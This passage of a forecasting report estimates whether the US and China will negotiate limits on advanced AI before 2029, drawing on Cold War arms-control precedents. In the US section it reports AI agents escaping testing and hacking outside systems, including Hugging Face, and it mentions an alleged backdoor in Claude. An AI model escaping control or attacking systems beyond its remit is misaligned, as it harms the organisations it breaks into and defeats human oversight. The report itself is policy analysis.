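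Governments can also restrain development without negotiating. MacCarthy and Schonander use Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment's term "parallel" for an approach in which each side acts for its own reasons and tells the other about it. If Congress capped training runs and Beijing then issued a similar rule, with no acknowledged bargaining between them, that would not count as formal talks, even though it would restrict AI companies more than years of fruitless talks would. The question here is whether the two governments will negotiate, so someone who mainly cares about restraint needs a separate estimate.

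Talks that are still secret at the end of March 2029 do not qualify, so the estimate will be slightly lower than the chance that talks take place at all. Roytburg points out that Bessent was proposing a formal channel to China in the same week that Trump was publicly rejecting controls on AI, so the president's speeches are a poor guide to what his officials discuss. But China Daily reported the New York session the next day, which suggests that official contacts on AI become public quickly, though any that stayed secret can't be counted.

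Finally, a proposed slowdown does not count as formal talks if the other government refuses to discuss it. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation complained about export controls, but the Americans would not negotiate over them, so that exchange was not a chip negotiation. A counterproposal does count, because a government that answers a proposed cap with a higher one has agreed to discuss limits.

In September 2026, neither government seemed ready to make such a proposal. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews.com, reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the United States to coordinate a slower pace with China. On 14 September, Trump replied that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering."

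### How wording changes a forecast

Under the rule, no official meeting so far counts as talks on limits. The Geneva and New York meetings were risk dialogues, and the summits produced plans for dialogue, the incident channel and statements about military use. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), also from ChinaTechNews.com, says that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. This alone would not rule out talks on limits, since a commitment comes only at the end of successful talks. The agenda Bessent described is stronger evidence, because it consisted of testing, incident warnings and human judgment.

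A looser definition, such as "formal talks about the risks of advanced AI", was already met in 2024, so a forecaster who used it would put the probability at 100%. Definitions in between cause less obvious disagreements. Suppose, for illustration, that two forecasters agree there is a 10% chance of negotiations on development before 2029, and a further 30% chance of negotiations that cover only release or use. If one counts both kinds and the other counts only the first, their forecasts will be 40% and 10%, even though they agree about what is likely to happen.

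The distinction between signing a treaty and being party to it may have affected forecasts on Metaculus. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires both countries to be party to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". A nearly identical question, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, requires only that they sign one. For 2030, forecasters gave the "party to" version 20% in October 2024 and the "signed" version 35% in January 2025. One would expect the "signed" version to be higher, because a country can sign a treaty and never become a party to it, as both countries have done so far with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. However, only 19 people had answered the "signed" version, so part of the gap may reflect who they were.

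Both questions are also broader than the rule in one respect. A treaty that required companies to report large training runs, without restricting them, could satisfy either question because it would monitor development. *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, a question on the prediction market site Manifold, is much narrower because it requires a halt or prohibition above some threshold, with serious enforcement. But a "coordinated policy" would also count, not just a formal agreement, so parallel restrictions might satisfy it without any talks that would meet the rule.

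The closest published question, on Metaculus, is whether the two countries will "reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029". It has the same deadline as the rule and, judging by its title, the same subject, but it concerns an agreement, which is a later step than talks. An agreement on development that both governments announced would nearly always satisfy the rule too, since officials would have had to negotiate it. The 9% forecast should therefore be close to a minimum for the probability of talks on limits, provided that forecasters had development itself in mind. The title leaves unclear whether an unsigned joint statement would count as an agreement, or whether restrictions on releasing models would count as limits on development. If some forecasters counted a deal on release, the 9% partly reflects outcomes that the rule excludes, so it is not a safe minimum.

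## How rival states came to negotiate limits on earlier weapons and technologies

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on several dangerous technologies despite deep distrust. The time they took to open talks after each danger became plain gives a first estimate for AI that doesn't depend on guessing what today's leaders think. The date of signature matters less because talks count under the rule above even if they fail.

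### The Baruch Plan

The danger of nuclear weapons became clear in August 1945, when American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On 14 June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to a United Nations commission for international control of atomic energy. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Andrei Gromyko responded five days later with a Soviet proposal. In December, ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's terms, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

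Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, long before Baruch presented his plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that he followed the talks closely and approved a clause on international inspection after the Americans attacked the Soviet position for lacking one. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

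The US-Soviet talks on nuclear control after the Second World War count as negotiations on limits under this report's definition because both governments proposed restrictions that would have applied to both. A government may join such talks without wanting them to succeed, for instance to avoid looking like the obstacle. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that radical schemes for control can win broad support. But these schemes were proposed soon after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One of the lessons quoted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* is that future technologies may not do such visible harm before governments try to control them.

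### The nuclear test ban

On 28 February 1954, the United States tested a fifteen-megaton bomb in the Pacific. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to the death of one crew member. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how protest spread around the world while the American government remained divided. President Dwight Eisenhower worried that testing made his country look like "warmongers", but the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to keep their technical lead.

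The deadlock broke in 1958, when the Soviet Union halted its nuclear tests at the end of March and put Washington under pressure to respond. Scientists from both sides spent the summer in Geneva working out how to detect violations. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year. Talks opened on 31 October, ten weeks after the scientists' report and four years and eight months after the Lucky Dragon incident. An official joint study by American and Chinese experts of how to check AI training runs would be a strong sign that talks on limits were near.

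A treaty took almost five more years, mainly because of a dispute over inspections. The Americans first asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. The Soviets usually offered three, and for a time none. Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Being behind made the Soviet Union wary of inspectors but did not keep it from negotiating, and it had been pressing for a test ban since the mid-1950s.

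In May 1960, the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of a nuclear test ban deal at that month's Paris summit. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then made both sides more eager to agree. On 5 August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. The treaty left out underground tests because the three countries could not agree on how to inspect them, and they kept developing weapons by testing underground.

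The wait for talks was about 15 months instead of 56 if negotiations began in May 1955, when the Soviet Union proposed a ban in a UN subcommittee. The Nuclear Museum uses that starting date, and JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* also counts more than eight years of negotiation before the signing.

### The three agreements of 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) took longest to arrange. The Cuban missile crisis made the danger of nuclear war plain in October 1962. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of it leading to war at one in three or higher. In January 1964 the United States proposed exploring a verified freeze on long-range nuclear forces, according to the Federation of American Scientists' web page *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The Soviet Union did not agree to talks until mid-1968.

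Some of the delay had causes unrelated to missiles. The State Department's Office of the Historian records that Soviet leaders tied arms talks to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. They eventually offered to start on 30 September 1968, but their troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the day they made the offer, and President Lyndon Johnson put off the announcement. He kept trying to arrange a summit after Richard Nixon won the November election, but Nixon let Moscow know that he "seriously objected". Talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, more than thirteen months after the date the Soviets had proposed. The next US presidential election is in November 2028, so a president-elect could similarly block an outgoing president's plans in the last weeks before 2029.

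*First Steps toward SALT, 1966–1969* argues that Johnson was too optimistic about Soviet willingness to accept American superiority. By 1969 that superiority was eroding, and spy satellites let each side count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors. An encyclopedia entry, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, credits these two changes with making talks possible. During the negotiations, the Soviet force of land-based intercontinental missiles grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500. On 26 May 1972, Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an agreement freezing the number of missile launchers for five years. Both sides could still modernise their missiles during the freeze.

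The more modest Incidents at Sea agreement of the same month responded to collisions between American and Soviet ships and dangerously close flying by their aircraft, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, Moscow accepted in November 1970, and the first session took place in October 1971, according to FAS. The navies needed only two nine-day sessions, which *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, another encyclopedia entry, attributes to the practical nature of the discussion. Because the agreement governs how ships and aircraft behave and does not restrict what either country builds, it is a better guide to the planned AI incident channel than to a cap on training.

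The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons as well as their production, which makes it a closer precedent for limits on AI development. Governments had known the danger for decades and had banned the use of these weapons in war in 1925. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with them separately from chemical weapons, and negotiations ran in Geneva from 1969 to 1971, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Nixon unilaterally renounced biological warfare in November 1969. The Soviet Union held out until March 1971 for a treaty that also covered chemical weapons, and that August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. The convention opened for signature in April 1972. It did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly kept a large biological weapons programme.

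| Case | Danger plain | Talks opened | Wait | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | August 1945 | June 1946 | 10 months | None |
| Nuclear test ban | February 1954 | October 1958 | 4 years 8 months | August 1963 |
| SALT | October 1962 | November 1969 | 7 years 1 month | May 1972 |
| Incidents at Sea | By March 1968 | October 1971 | 3 years 7 months | May 1972 |
| Biological weapons | 1925, or 1968 if one counts from the British proposal | 1969 | 44 years, or about 1 year | April 1972 |

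The median wait is 3 years 7 months or 4 years 8 months, depending on which date is used for biological weapons, so four years is a fair round figure. The median depends a good deal on including the naval agreement, which did not limit development. Without that agreement, the median is about three years or about six, again depending on the biological weapons date.

All of these precedents may be too encouraging for another reason. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology without a ready substitute. The superpowers could still test underground when they stopped testing in the air, and they had nuclear weapons when they renounced biological ones. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute. But the finding is about restrictions, and the Baruch talks show that rivals have at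 least negotiated over a weapon with no substitute.

### China's record

China was not a party to any of these talks when they opened. It refused to join the test ban, which it saw, with some justification, as aimed at itself. According to Burr and Montford, Kennedy's advisers hoped the treaty would isolate Beijing, and also considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese nuclear programme. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

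Since then, China has declined to negotiate limits on the size of its nuclear arsenal while the American arsenal is much larger. The two countries held arms control consultations on 6 November 2023. In July 2024 China confirmed that it would not hold another round (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024). The Foreign Ministry said that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). Wang's *Arms control consultations with US halted* (2024), published by the state-owned China Daily, gave the same reason and called on Washington to respect China's core interests.

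The stated reason resembles Soviet complaints about Vietnam, which delayed SALT but did not prevent it. The difference in arsenals may be a more lasting obstacle. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in September 2026 that China appeared to be racing for nuclear parity "rather than negotiate controls from 'behind'", and saw a parallel with AI. He also listed contacts that broke down for unrelated reasons. China suspended climate talks and military contacts after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and during the 2023 spy balloon incident the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defence secretary on a crisis line.

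China accepted one important nuclear limit from a weaker position when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, after taking part in the negotiations and finishing a series of tests. Those talks included dozens of countries, and the treaty did not limit the size of any country's arsenal. The United States and China have not begun direct talks on limiting their arsenals in the 62 years since China's first nuclear test.

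### Why agreements are rare

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find the rarity of agreements puzzling because two rivals could save the cost of an arms race by agreeing in advance to its likely outcome. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could remove that fear, so an explanation must also account for why states refuse to admit them.

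They explain it with a trade-off between transparency and security. In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches for signs of it. In slightly simplified notation, a deal without inspections is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the two sides create by avoiding an arms race or war. G is what the cheater gains if it gets the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished. k is the cost of the programme, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is its temptation to cheat.

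Inspections make cheating easier to detect and therefore less attractive. But inspectors also learn where the inspected state is weak, and if they learn enough, their government may gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. An agreement therefore needs inspections thorough enough to deter cheating but not so thorough that they endanger the state that admits them. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements. In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned only about violations, however tempting it was to cheat.

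Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly it was armed. In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987 after narrowing the inspections, which included using a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of the others.

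Coe and Vaynman expect anything that closely resembles a civilian product to be harder to limit, which would make an agreement on AI less likely. But their theory is about agreements, and talks are more common. The first round of INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, failed. President Jimmy Carter's negotiations for a full test ban began in 1977 and collapsed in 1980 as relations soured after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. The theory is a reason to expect fewer talks only to the extent that officials foresee a deadlock over inspections and decide not to start.

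In her own book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role. She argues that political upheaval in a rival state makes its intentions harder to predict, so a government that had written off cooperation may think it worth trying, with strict monitoring. Before the INF Treaty, each side had reason to wonder whether the other had changed, the Americans because of new Soviet leaders and the Soviets because of Ronald Reagan's political troubles. If she is right, an unsettled period in Washington or Beijing would not necessarily hurt the prospects for talks.

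### Guest's 2023 estimate

Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, made the most direct attempt to apply this history to the United States and China. In 2023 he estimated the prospects for an agreement, with verification, to regulate AI training runs and prevent catastrophes from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. He thought such an agreement would first require a "risk awareness moment". His separate post *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* defines this as a point after which concern about extreme AI risks is high enough to make extreme measures "possible, though not inevitable". An accident, a book or a gradual change of opinion could bring this about.

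Guest believed that policy elites, and probably the public, would have to reach this point in at least one of the two countries. A worried government could then offer the other concessions to join. He also expected concern to spread, and was about 70% confident that if American elites reached this point, Chinese elites would do so within a year.

His main forecast was a 40% chance that the two countries would negotiate seriously. It assumes that elites and the public in both countries have had their risk awareness moments and that AI safety advocates push hard for the agreement, an effort he thought would take 20 to 30 of the roughly 100 people then working on long-term AI governance. He estimated a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would informally agree on what to seek and a 70% chance that serious negotiations with China would follow, which multiply to 42%. He arrived at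 both estimates by introspection because he could find no good data on how often proposed agreements come about.

Guest did have data on the time needed to reach a signed agreement. He averaged the times for five groups of past agreements, weighting each group by how relevant he thought it was.

| Group of agreements | Weight | Mean time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet and US-Russian nuclear arms control | 10% | 3.4 |
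| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average time to signature is 4.5 years, or 3.3 years without the safeguards agreements. The groups overlap, and some are measured from the start of formal negotiations while others are measured from the first written proposal. Guest expected frightened leaders to move faster than usual, so he estimated about four years from the risk awareness moments to signature, with a 90% interval of two to eight years.

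Guest's four years match the median wait in the historical cases only by coincidence. His figure covers the negotiations themselves, which he expected to open within months of the risk awareness moments. On his view, the chance of talks before 2029 depends mostly on whether those moments come in time, and he gave no probability for that. His 40% also applies to a demanding agreement with intrusive checks. Talks about any reciprocal restriction on development should be somewhat easier to start.

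### From waiting times to a probability

The historical waits give a rough probability that talks on limits will begin before the deadline. Suppose that talks will begin eventually, that the median wait from now is four years, and that the chance of their starting is the same each year until they do. The chance that they begin within t months is then 1 − 2^(−t/48), which is about 30% for the 25 months before the deadline, or roughly 16% a year. A median of three years would raise the 25-month figure to 38%, and a median of six would lower it to 21%.

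The weakest assumption in this calculation is that talks will happen at all. The five cases are well known because governments did negotiate, and rivalries that never led to talks have no start date to include in the table. The omitted case most like this one is the US-Chinese nuclear relationship, which has gone 62 years without talks on limits. If the chance that the two countries will ever negotiate limits on AI is, purely for illustration, 50%, and the same median applies if they do, the estimate falls from 30% to 15%.

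Five cases are also a small sample, and four of them involve the same two rivals within a single generation. The chance of talks varied from year to year as well. SALT was close to impossible at the height of the dispute over Vietnam and then nearly began in 1968, so an average rate hides how talks could be unlikely for long periods and possible only briefly.

AI also changes much faster than missiles did, which might shorten the wait for talks on limits. Official talks in New York came five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, whereas the two navies took 43 months to get from a proposal to a first session. If the median wait were two years, the 30% estimate would rise to 51%, without allowing for the possibility that such talks never happen. But the New York talks were only a risk dialogue, and governments have found it easier to discuss accidents than to give up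 capabilities.

A starting estimate of about 15% seems reasonable, though the historical record could support anything from 10% to 25%. Even 15% may be too high, because in most of the historical cases the time to an agreement is counted from an event that neither side could dispute, such as a destroyed city, a poisoned crew or a damaged ship. Nothing comparable has happened yet with AI, and the two governments may not agree that the danger is clear.

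## Estimating whether both governments see advanced AI as dangerous

Both governments have acknowledged in writing that advanced AI carries risks, first in the Bletchley Declaration and again in the texts that set up their dialogue. But a government can believe this and still see no reason to restrict what its companies build. The condition therefore has to be narrower than acknowledging risk, and it needs a test that doesn't depend on knowing what leaders privately believe.

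Forecasters can infer what a government believes from what it says, spends, tests and forbids. Acts that require a sacrifice deserve the most weight. A president can tell a summit that people must stay in control of AI without giving anything up. But if his officials keep a leading company's new model off the market for weeks, they lose some of the country's lead, so they presumably think the model is dangerous.

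Warnings from scientists and company heads are evidence of a government's view only if officials act on them. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier", according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. On 14 September, after a weekend of warnings from industry leaders, Trump called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", as Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported. The letter is good evidence that people who build AI are worried, but Trump's reply is better evidence of the government's view.

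### Three dangers that lead to different talks

Officials who fear that criminals, terrorists or other non-state actors will misuse AI have reason to discuss who can obtain models and how to warn each other of an attack. Those who fear losing control over AI itself have reason instead to discuss pauses, caps on training and tests that a model must pass before its developer goes further.

Finally, each government might fear that the other will gain a decisive advantage by building AI good enough to win a war or dictate terms. The obvious response is to build such AI first, although mutual fear of missiles eventually led the United States and the Soviet Union to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

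Talks on limits are most likely to follow from fear of losing control of AI. This section estimates the probability that the people who decide AI policy in both capitals believe that building more capable AI could gravely harm their own country, even if no criminal obtained it and no rival used it as a weapon. Harm from an accident in the other country's laboratory counts. The definition leaves out talks that start purely from fear of a rival, as SALT largely did, so the estimate will somewhat understate the chance that fear of any kind could bring the two sides to negotiate.

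Fear of misuse could also lead a government to believe that developing advanced AI is itself dangerous. Many Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. An official who expected a powerful model to be published eventually and reach criminals might decide that the only safe course was not to train it. Neither government has drawn that conclusion in public.

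### The United States: from winning the race to restricting releases

In 2025, the Trump administration mainly feared losing the AI race to China. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites Vance's declaration that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" as an example of the administration's new tone. That July, the government's AI Action Plan described winning the race as a national security imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Trump promised that "America is going to win it", CIO Dive reported.

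Claude Mythos Preview changed the US government's view of AI misuse. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 article in the newsletter Geopolitechs, cites reports that the model could quickly turn the software flaws it found into working attacks. Developers had not yet fixed most of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details and let only a few trusted outsiders use the model. On 24 April, a Treasury official told the media that AI would be on the agenda for the Beijing summit. Two weeks later, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) noted that the administration was considering a mandatory government review of new models before release.

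The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to work on the secure deployment of frontier models. It encouraged developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators access 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Its spending provisions focused on cyber defence, directing officials to look for grant money for AI tools that detect software flaws and to hire more cybersecurity specialists.

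In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. The companies paused training on new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. In the better-known case, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack. Helen Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, called the attack "the most visceral evidence we have so far" of what losing control of AI could look like.

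No criminal directed these attacks, which makes them better evidence of loss of control than anything Mythos did. But they were far less severe than the disasters that preceded earlier arms talks. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but in September it was still unclear whether the federal government had.

The administration gave up the most when it restricted American models. It applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, which took them off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress calls the result a secret, de facto licensing system. Conner (2026) explained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that in October the government still had not published the framework behind this system, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.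 If the framework includes tests for models that evade oversight, that would be good evidence that officials fear loss of control, but tests of hacking skill alone would be evidence only that they fear misuse.

The framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. The Center for American Progress connects this exemption with American technology companies' strong opposition to restricting the models. The exemption is strange for a government worried about criminals, who can download the models freely. Commercial pressure has evidently outweighed that worry in at least one case.

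The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, reportedly found that China's DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. Geopolitechs suggests that a gap of months gives Washington a reason to involve China, because restrictions on a model like Mythos would achieve little if an equally capable Chinese model soon became available to everyone. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar figure. In June he warned that the United States could lose its six-to-nine-month lead if it regulated AI too much, according to Moriarty's *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026).

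Trump has moved less than his officials. In September he said that the country already had guardrails to regulate and prosecute AI companies, according to KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

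These statements contradict his government's conduct less than they seem to. Export controls are existing law, and the release framework is formally voluntary, so Trump can hold back a particular model and still think he needs no new rules. But he would be unlikely to call AI almost completely good if he seriously expected it to escape human control.

Bessent is closer to the relevant belief. He told his New York audience in November that the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced, according to The Straits Times. In September he had said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That objection leaves open whether he would see a danger worth pausing for if China paused too. However, when he called Chinese models "dangerous" after the Shenzhen summit, his reason was their use in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported.

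In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes both Bessent and Vance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the group had to reconcile "fiercely divided" Cabinet factions. The US government's view of the danger is therefore unsettled, and a few appointments or one bad incident could change it.

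### China: what "human control" means

Chinese leaders talk about losing control of AI more readily than Trump does. Xi devoted one of the four main parts of his speech at Shanghai's AI conference in July to safety. He asked countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control" and to set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to the Xinhua report reproduced by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, he repeated the phrase about human control in Shenzhen and called for closer coordination with the United States against AI's security risks.

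The phrase might mean that Xi wants a person to make every decision to fire a nuclear weapon, the state to keep control over what AI systems tell the public, or developers to avoid building systems they cannot stop. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees a similarity between the Chinese account of September's summit and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, and notes that China considers AI risks partly from the perspective of "regime and party security". Only the third meaning, about systems that developers cannot stop, would clearly amount to seeing advanced AI as dangerous.

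The Center for American Progress argues that Beijing could fear losing control of AI because a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten the Communist Party's rule. It thinks Beijing probably trusts its own laboratories and worries more about an American company rushing out a model under competitive pressure. This is a plausible inference about Chinese thinking. If it is right, Chinese leaders may already believe that advanced AI is dangerous, at least when American companies build it, but see no reason to restrict Chinese companies.

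Chinese regulation is weaker evidence of this fear than its volume suggests. Companies whose services can sway public opinion must file their algorithms and security assessments with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. China introduced rules on generative AI in 2023 and has since added rules on human-like chatbots and an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw. These rules mostly govern services and their output. Some Chinese legal scholars have proposed licences for models above a threshold of compute or capability, which would come much closer to limiting development, but these are only drafts.

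An official Chinese technical committee's decision to publish a realistic assessment of the weaknesses of Chinese models is more telling, because governments do not usually publicize their own industry's faults during a competition. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, took the decision as a sign that China was treating AI risks more seriously.

Scholars who advise the government but do not speak for it go further than the rules do. In a May 2026 essay, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social problems, and used Mythos as an example of how fast the risks were growing. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the essay and reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua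 and Cai Cuihong of Fudan both listed loss of control among the subjects for talks with Washington.

Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, is more cautious. In September she said the clearest opportunity for early cooperation was on misuse by non-state actors, and she treated malfunctioning AI systems as a separate subject. She also acknowledged that Beijing had not publicly set a clear agenda for the dialogue, which is a reason to be cautious about how far her government shares experts' worries.

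Chinese laboratory heads have also begun to discuss the subject. According to Xiao, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have talked about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, and have stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further and called for some form of coordinated pacing, so Chinese officials would hear less alarm from their own industry than American officials would from theirs.

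### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues compared the two countries' concerns using 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, corporate white papers and the technical reports that companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations to focus on what each side told its domestic audience. Researchers read the texts line by line in the original languages and tagged 430 passages by the risks and policies they mentioned. Two of the researchers then independently graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and resolved disagreements by discussion.

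The overlap was strong on two ordinary product concerns, transparency to users and reliability, and weak on privacy. The most relevant category here, "dangerous capabilities", received a moderate grade because it contained both agreement and disagreement. The researchers found "quite strong overlap" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though American documents mentioned the danger more often. They found some common ground on cyberattacks. They also found some Chinese concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human oversight, but far more discussion of these risks in the United States.

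Even where the two sides named the same danger, they sometimes understood it differently. A state-linked Chinese think tank tested whether models gave out information about hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. American officials asked how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than information the person could find online. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard, then removed the reference from a later draft.

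The comparison is a rough guide to what governments believe, because 115 of the 241 Chinese passages came from companies and only 82 from state or party documents. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later rescinded. The researchers discussed their tagging of the texts with each other but did not formally measure how consistent it was. All the documents predate Mythos and the July incidents. If the comparison were repeated now, the gap on loss of control might well be smaller, partly because Chinese experts discuss it more and the current White House discusses it less than Biden's did.

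### The suspicion that safety means containment

Many Chinese analysts suspect that the United States uses AI safety to hold China back. According to Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in unofficial US-China dialogues, they believe Washington proposes guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. They ask why a country that truly feared frontier AI would race ahead without first regulating its own companies. Some also fear that joint testing would let American intelligence examine Chinese models, and a request for inspectors to access weights and code would probably cross a red line.

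American conduct gives China some grounds for distrust. Chow reported that former US officials have recommended safety talks partly because the talks would reveal Chinese vulnerabilities. Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards. The distrust is mutual. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

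The restrictions on Mythos and Fable are the best evidence against the containment theory, since they held back American companies while Chinese open models remained exempt. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a condition that the United States prove any rules would bind American companies too. The restrictions bear on that condition, and the Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already largely met it, though Beijing can hardly verify this while the framework remains secret.

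A Chinese official can believe both that AI might escape human control and that Washington exaggerates the danger for its own benefit. Suspicion of Washington therefore doesn't show that Beijing sees no danger. But it makes American warnings less persuasive there, so what Chinese scientists observe themselves is more likely to change their leaders' minds. Relatedly, Toner recommends that the United States simply show China what it is observing and how it is responding.

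The broadcaster's other condition was that the two sides distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". This implies that some threats are genuine, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry did not concede when it dismissed the American debate about slowing down as fear-mongering. It is unclear from the post whether the broadcaster counts loss of control as a genuine threat.

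### Which fears the two governments share

| Danger | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | A stated aim of the dialogue, and the likely reason for restricting Mythos | Xi's calls to prevent misuse, and a July conference statement against AI abuse by terrorists and criminals |
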